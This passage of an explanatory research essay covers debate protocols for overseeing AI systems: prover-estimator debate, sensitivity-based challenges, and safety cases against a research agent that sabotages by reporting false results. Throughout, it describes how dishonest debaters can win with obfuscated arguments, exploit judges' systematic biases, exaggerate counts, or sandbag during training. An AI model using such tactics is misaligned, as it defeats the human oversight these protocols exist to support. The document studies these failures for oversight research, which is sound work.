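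In related simulations, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc had one model challenge another's answers to difficult exam questions. Answers that the challenger accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the challenger rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model was instructed to defend.

None of these experiments tested a long text with many small errors. Each question had a right answer, and one bug was enough to make a program wrong, so a critic could win by finding a single flaw. A closer test would give the judge reviews like the 300-claim report, some with 17 leaning verdicts and others with 17 scattered ones. It would then measure how often debate led to the right decision about the recommendation.

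### When the judge is wrong in a predictable way

People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. Suppose most doctors trust the defective questionnaire that 20 of the 66 favourable studies used. A challenger that correctly calls it defective will lose the debate, and if this happens often in training, the challenger will learn not to mention such defects.

Random mistakes are less worrying than systematic ones, which debaters can exploit. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random mistakes to average out over training. The digit experiment shows the difference on a small scale. With random pixels, the classifier's mistakes were fairly scattered, but in debates the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the rules made it hard to prove that a digit was not an 8.

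Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, choosing better ones, training them, or avoiding questions on which people are unreliable. Using several judges helps little if they share a belief. Human judges may also become less useful as models improve. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods of supervising AI systems seemed effective, and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models become more capable.

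Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) offers a partial solution for debates in which the human judge's answers can be both noisy and systematically wrong. Asking the judge repeatedly reduces the noise, but the debate must also give a safe result when a small share of the answers are systematically wrong and nobody knows which ones.

It is hard to decide which questions to measure that share over. Judges might be wrong about only 1% of ordinary medical questions, but if debaters steer every dispute towards that 1%, the judges could be wrong about most of the questions they have to decide. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased. A challenger could then keep the defective questionnaire from reaching a judge who trusts it. Blocking would need a limit, though, or debaters could use it to avoid any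 question they expected to lose.

### A limit on the share of errors

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

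1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the share of wrong answers below a limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim holds only in a *low-stakes* setting, where a few bad decisions can do little damage. If a single bad decision could be disastrous, a low error rate would not be enough.

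By this definition, a single verdict in the 300-claim report is low-stakes, but 17 wrongly favourable verdicts can reverse the recommendation. Buhl and colleagues allow for this by assuming that every error does as much harm as it can, then asking how many bad actions sabotage would require and whether the agent could take that many. If 17 wrong verdicts are enough, the error rate ε must be below 17/300, or about 5.7%. At 5%, the report could have 15 errors, and the recommendation would survive even if all of them were wrongly favourable. If the errors were scattered at random over the verdicts, the recommendation would usually survive even an error rate of 30%. So the low-stakes condition can hold when errors lean one way, but it requires a much lower error rate.

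The limit also has to apply to each report. Suppose the agent writes 100 reports with 300 claims each and gets 1% of the claims wrong. Those 300 errors are enough to reverse the recommendations of 17 reports if they are concentrated there. Buhl and colleagues' calculation requires that separate runs cannot coordinate, which is one reason for the resets. But copies of a model that share a bias can make the same mistake in every report without coordinating.

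A second difficulty is that ε counts only wrong answers. The omissions and doubtful classifications in the 300-claim report might not count as wrong, because each statement can be true or at least defensible. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debate might not catch errors that are harmless individually but harmful together. Debating the agent's actions while it works would reduce this risk, and they mention unexploitable search as another possible remedy.

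They also propose a stricter check on the finished paper, with several debates on questions such as whether it contains any untrue claims. The company would use the paper only if it passed every debate. For a long text, this has the same problem as looking for at least one error, because an accurate checker would reject nearly every long paper, including many with sound conclusions. If the checker ignored small errors to avoid this, it could let accumulated errors through. It would be more useful to debate whether the number and direction of the errors could change the conclusion.

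Buhl and colleagues say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. Nobody yet knows how to rule out the possibility that a model deliberately avoids good strategies in training so that training will not reinforce them. The sketch also needs a form of debate in which obfuscated arguments lose. Buhl and colleagues hope a newer form, prover-estimator debate, will do this, but it gives useful answers only when small changes in the probabilities of the supporting claims do not change the conclusion.

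## Debate rules that reject arguments sensitive to small errors

In an ordinary debate, a dishonest system can win with an obfuscated argument because its opponent has to identify which step is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. One AI system, the *prover*, still defends a claim by splitting it into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, only has to estimate the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then has to identify a wrong estimate and show whether it is too high or too low.

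### How prover-estimator debate works

Suppose the prover defends the recommendation in the 300-claim report:

1. The estimator gives a probability that the recommendation is right. The more it agrees with the prover, the larger the prover's small initial reward.
2. The prover splits the recommendation into smaller claims, such as the 99 verdicts.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false verdicts. Together these imply a probability for each verdict and a new one for the recommendation.
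4. The prover says whether the estimator's first probability for the recommendation was too high, too low or about right. If the new probability differs from the first in the direction the prover named, the prover gains. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover picks the verdict on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and the two systems debate that verdict in the same way.
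6. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the truth, and in which direction.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow each round, so exposing a lie late in the debate can make up for all the prover's earlier losses.

Under these rules, the prover gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument. In the 100-step argument with one wrong step that neither system can locate, the estimator can treat each step as equally likely to be the single wrong one. It then assigns the conclusion a 0% chance of being true and each step a 99% chance of being correct. If the prover picks a step and bets that 99% is too low, it wins 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero.

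### Why the argument has to be stable

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a sound argument. If all 100 steps are right, it can still claim that one of them is wrong and give each step a 99% probability of being right. This completely denies a true conclusion, but each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the honest prover has only a very small error to expose at any step.

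The majority vote is much harder to deny in this way. Suppose 66 studies actually support the treatment, but the estimator gives the recommendation no chance of being right. To be consistent, it must treat at least 17 of the 66 favourable verdicts as wrong, so it must give at least one of them a chance of about 26% or more of being wrong. The prover picks that verdict, and the judge opens the study and finds the verdict correct, so the estimator is off by about 26 percentage points or more.

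These two arguments differ in *stability*. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its supporting claims cannot greatly change the probability of its conclusion. More precisely, a split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each smaller claim can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. For the majority of 66 out of 99, ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9, while for the 100-step argument it is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to sensitivity analysis in a medical review, in which researchers drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

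The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability wrongly, which caused an error in its main theorem. That definition limited the errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each claim given which earlier claims are true. The corrected definition limits the errors in each claim's overall probability. The change matters because errors can occur together. An estimator might assign a 10% chance to 17 particular favourable verdicts all being wrong, and a 90% chance to every verdict being right. Each of the 17 then has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but if the first is wrong, the second is certain to be wrong too. A small limit on conditional errors would exclude this case, even though systematic errors behave this way. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and joined the paper as authors.

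### What the theory guarantees

*Completeness* means that an honest prover can win. If the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and every split is ρ-stable, then whatever the estimator does, the prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting.

*Soundness* means that a dishonest prover cannot do as well on average. For any prover strategy, there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power that limits the prover's average reward to about s/ρ^(d+1), where s is the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that is right 80% of the time is therefore limited to about 80% of what an honest one can secure.

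Errors can lower a prover's score only slightly. With ρ = 4 and two levels, an honest prover secures a score of 1/64, and being wrong on a fifth of the questions lowers that score by about 0.003. The last round alone can be worth up to 1, so detecting this difference in training might take a great many debates.

Soundness does not depend on stability, because the estimator can still defeat an unstable argument from a dishonest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. That is reasonable if rejecting an answer does no harm, but rejecting a correct review could deny patients a treatment that works.

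The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the prover could still be wrong about an important one. The estimator has to assign a probability to every combination of answers, and 99 verdicts have about 6 × 10^29 combinations, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers. Developers would have to rely on ordinary training to find a good estimator.

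The prover and estimator also need similar abilities. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both can use the same knowledge and methods. A stronger or very different prover could make arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

### Measuring how sensitive an argument is

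Li and colleagues remove several of these limits with a simpler protocol. A challenger either shows that an argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of its claims to check. The challenger decides which to do by calculating the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*.

A *sensitive block* is a set of claims that would reverse the conclusion if all their answers changed. When the 300-claim report counts 66 studies in favour, any 17 of the favourable verdicts form a sensitive block, but 16 are too few. When it counts only 50, each favourable verdict is a sensitive block by itself.

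Fractional block sensitivity gives each sensitive block B a weight w(B) and makes the total as large as possible:

maximise the sum of w(B) over all sensitive blocks

subject to w(B) ≥ 0, and for each claim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1

If blocks could not share claims, 66 favourable verdicts would make three blocks of 17, with 15 verdicts left over. Fractional weights let the blocks overlap, so the fractional block sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. This is the same number as before because a split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

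This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that always comes with a second one, its *dual*, with the same answer. The dual gives weights to claims instead of blocks:

minimise the sum of t(i) over all claims i

subject to t(i) ≥ 0, and for each sensitive block, the weights of its claims add up to at least 1

The dual weights show how often to check each claim. For the count of 66, each favourable verdict has a weight of 1/17. Unfavourable verdicts have a weight of zero because errors in them could only strengthen the majority. Dividing each weight by the total gives a probability, so the challenger picks each of the 66 favourable verdicts with probability 1/66.

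The weights are more useful when some claims matter more than others. Suppose the report recommends the treatment only if most studies support it and one large safety study found no serious harm. The safety claim can reverse the recommendation on its own, so its weight is 1, and the total weight rises to about 4.9. The challenger checks the safety claim about 20% of the time and each favourable verdict about 1.2% of the time. If it were equally likely to pick any of the 67 claims, it would check the safety claim only 1.5% of the time.

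Finding the weights is easy for a majority vote, where all favourable verdicts count equally. It can be much harder for a complicated aggregation rule, because the number of sensitive blocks can grow exponentially with the number of claims.

### The protocol and its proof

The debaters and the judge first agree on an aggregation rule, the number of levels d and a limit on sensitivity, ρ. The debate then goes like this:

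1. The defender states whether the main claim is true.
2. It splits the claim into smaller ones and says whether each is true. If these answers do not lead to its stated conclusion under the aggregation rule, it loses.
3. The challenger calculates the fractional block sensitivity. If it is above ρ, the defender loses.
4. Otherwise, the challenger uses the dual weights to pick one smaller claim at random, and the defender splits that claim in the same way.
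5. After d levels, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The defender wins if its answer matches the judge's.

A defender whose main answer is false loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. It must have answered at least one of the smaller claims wrongly, because correct answers to all of them would have led to the correct conclusion. Correcting all the wrong answers would reverse the defender's conclusion, so the wrongly answered claims form a sensitive block and their dual weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, so the challenger picks a wrongly answered claim with probability at least 1/ρ. The same argument applies at each level, so after d levels the judge sees a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, unless the defender has already lost by breaking a rule.

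If the AI system counts 66 favourable studies and the claimed majority is false, one run catches a wrong verdict at least 17/66, or about 26%, of the time. Eleven independent runs catch at least one wrong verdict about 96% of the time.

The table shows how the sensitivity changes with the number of studies the AI system counts in favour. The last column gives the number of runs needed for at least a 95% chance of catching a false majority.

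| Studies counted in favour | Wrong verdicts that would reverse the majority | Sensitivity | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 149 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 26 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 11 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 7 |

With a limit of ρ = 4, the defender immediately loses in the first three rows, even if its count is correct. The lowest count that passes is 66, since 65 has a sensitivity of about 4.1.

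The savings are larger with more levels. Suppose each of the 99 verdicts rests on a majority of 99 smaller claims. Checking everything would take 9,801 judgements. With ρ = 4, each run catches a false recommendation at least one time in 16, so 47 runs are enough for a 95% chance of catching it.

The challenger only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the answers, not which answers are wrong, so the defender gains nothing by hiding a flaw from both debaters. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average. Each debater can follow one fixed honest strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator may have to tailor its strategy to the prover's.

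### Why cleverer questions cannot do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, using only the answers to questions, can greatly reduce this number of judgements. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every question at the bottom is different, a checker that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 0.9ρ^d judgements. That is at least 15 for two levels with ρ = 4, and at least 90 for a chain of 99 steps.

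The proof relies on a sensitive block that the checker rarely examines, which always exists if the sensitivity is high. Changing the human judgements on that block alone reverses the right answer, but the checker detects the change only if it examines one of those claims. It therefore gives nearly the same verdict in both cases and has to be wrong in one of them.

The lower bound counts every judgement that an honest challenger consults or predicts, as well as the judge's own. It is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where only the number of judgements made by the judge stays the same however long the argument is. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could settle the same tree of claims with a single question to the judge, but the time required would grow with the size of the whole tree, which is usually far too much.

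The bound therefore rules out large savings from better debating rules alone. Large savings might still come from a split with lower sensitivity, or from a method that uses some knowledge of how the judgements work. Computer scientists have found much stronger proof systems for programs by using the programs' code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the equivalent code for human judgement.

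### Good reports with some errors

The guarantee for an honest defender assumes that the defender can answer every claim correctly, but a long AI-written text will usually contain a few errors. Suppose five of the 66 favourable verdicts are wrong. The recommendation is still right because 61 studies support the treatment. But each run has a 7.6% chance of picking a wrong verdict, so 11 runs will pick at least one about 58% of the time. If losing one run is enough for rejection, this sound report will be rejected more often than not.

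The reader can count the lost runs instead. The defender loses about 8% of runs with five wrong verdicts, but at least 26% with a false majority. The earlier test of 20 favourable verdicts, which allows up to two errors, relies on the same difference. With more levels, the two cases become difficult to tell apart. In the two-level example, the defender might lose only one run in 16, or about 6%, when the recommendation is false. It would lose just as often with a true recommendation if 6% of the claims at the bottom were wrong.

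The sensitivity limit also gives the defender a reason to exaggerate. If 60 studies support the treatment and the defender says so, it loses at once, because a count of 60 has a sensitivity of 5.5, which is above the limit. If it wrongly counts six more studies as favourable, it passes the sensitivity check and has about a 35% chance of surviving 11 runs. The soundness guarantee does not prevent this, because the main claim is true. A limit of ρ = 6 would remove the incentive in this case but would require more runs.

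### Arguments that need every step

Many sound arguments are chains, and these protocols are of little use for long ones. In a chain of 99 steps, each step is a sensitive block, so ρ is 99. Checking one random step per run would take 296 runs to have a 95% chance of finding a single wrong step, while reading all 99 steps would find it.

Rearranging the chain does not help. A chain of 256 steps can be split into four parts at each of four levels, so that every split has a sensitivity of only 4, but the chance of catching one wrong step in a run is still 1/4^4, or one in 256.

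In the discussion of the 2025 post, Beth Barnes pointed out that the stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. At the time, the requirement was that an error in the conclusion had to be smaller than the largest error in its parts. The corrected version allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so it can accept short chains, but her objection still applies to long ones.

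Barnes also argued that the result should not much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. She had always thought the hard part was distinguishing long, unstable honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A protocol that rejects both is sound, but it leaves that problem unsolved. However, she thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

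Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs in Lean for mathematical claims, where every step matters, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This division suits a literature review fairly well, but it may not suit a legal argument, which can depend on a long series of steps that are hard to express in Lean.

### When the split or the judgements are wrong

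Both protocols need a correct split, in which true answers to the smaller claims lead to the right conclusion. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify that a split is correct, and a debater whose split fails this check loses. The rule may reject some correct splits that are hard to verify. In the 300-claim report, a judge would have to decide whether a majority of these 99 studies settles the question. If the AI system left out 40 unfavourable studies, every verdict could be right and the defender would win every run.

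AISI expects most practical arguments to have at least one such weak point. For example, an AI system may have to restate a vague question before gathering evidence, and a bad restatement could ruin everything that follows. A single decisive claim is a serious problem only if the split leaves it out. If included, it raises the sensitivity by only 1, as the safety claim did. The theory of prover-estimator debate assumes that everyone already knows the unstable parts of the argument, an assumption AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

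Dependent evidence can make an argument look more stable than it is. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a stable argument exists whenever the claims at the bottom have enough independent evidence. The method combines the evidence by majority vote and comes from John von Neumann's work on error correction. But if 20 studies use the same defective questionnaire, they should not count as 20 separate votes. An AI system could also divide one study into ten findings and count each separately, which would lower the calculated sensitivity without adding evidence.

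Random checks reveal a shared flaw only if the judge recognises it. The proofs define a correct answer as one that agrees with human judgement, so they don't protect against a bias that the judge applies every time.

A commenter on the 2025 post described judges who find positive-sounding claims more probable than negative ones. Because the prover chooses the wording, it could make their judgements contradict one another and then collect a reward whichever way the estimator answered. Irving replied that debate is a shortcut for a much longer process in which people would judge every branch of the argument. If their biases would spoil even that process, debate cannot correct for them, although some protocols may withstand certain kinds of bias. He was particularly concerned about AI safety research, because people like to believe that new safety methods will work.

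### Doing without the second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a single AI system that has to prove its answer to a weaker verifier. Debate relies on two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful, and they question whether that is realistic. Two copies of the same model might share a blind spot or a hidden aim.

One of their methods works for calculations that still give the right answer even if a small share of their human judgements are wrong. Li and colleagues show that this condition is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity in which every claim has the same weight. For the count of 66, weighting all 99 verdicts equally gives a sensitivity of 99/17, or about 5.8, instead of 3.9, because the verifier also spends time on the unfavourable verdicts.

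The difference is greater when one claim is decisive. With the safety claim added, a single wrong judgement can reverse the recommendation, so equal weights would give a sensitivity of 100, which unequal weights reduce to 4.9.

Neither approach is better in every case. *How to Avoid Debate* requires a complete description of the calculation at the start, while Li and colleagues let the defender split each claim as the debate proceeds. The other main method in *How to Avoid Debate* assumes that the judgements follow a certain kind of algebraic pattern. The lower bound does not apply to this method, because the verifier can learn more from such a pattern than from a black box. However, nobody has shown that human judgements about medical studies follow such a pattern.

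### Tests with real models

There have been few experiments on these debate rules so far. Li and colleagues report none for their protocol. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models, and the training did not work.

The researchers used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with about one billion parameters, and larger commercial models replaced the human judge. The researchers trained the estimator in every round and the prover in every fifth round, because the theory requires the estimator to adapt to the prover.

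The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, with no clear improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

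Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives do not automatically produce honest behaviour in training. They blame a structural mismatch rather than the size of the models, but they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy judgements among their limitations. A model that cannot split a claim sensibly is a poor test of whether the protocol rewards honest splits. Guan and Hou don't regard the result as a refutation, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

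They recommend checking that the judge's verdicts are consistent and that the smaller claims support the larger ones before any further training. Jacob Pfau proposed a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. Debaters who can see a textbook proof would argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, in front of a judge who cannot see the proof. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges who study each case closely, and a stricter standard of success that requires judges to reach the right answer very reliably rather than just beat a baseline.
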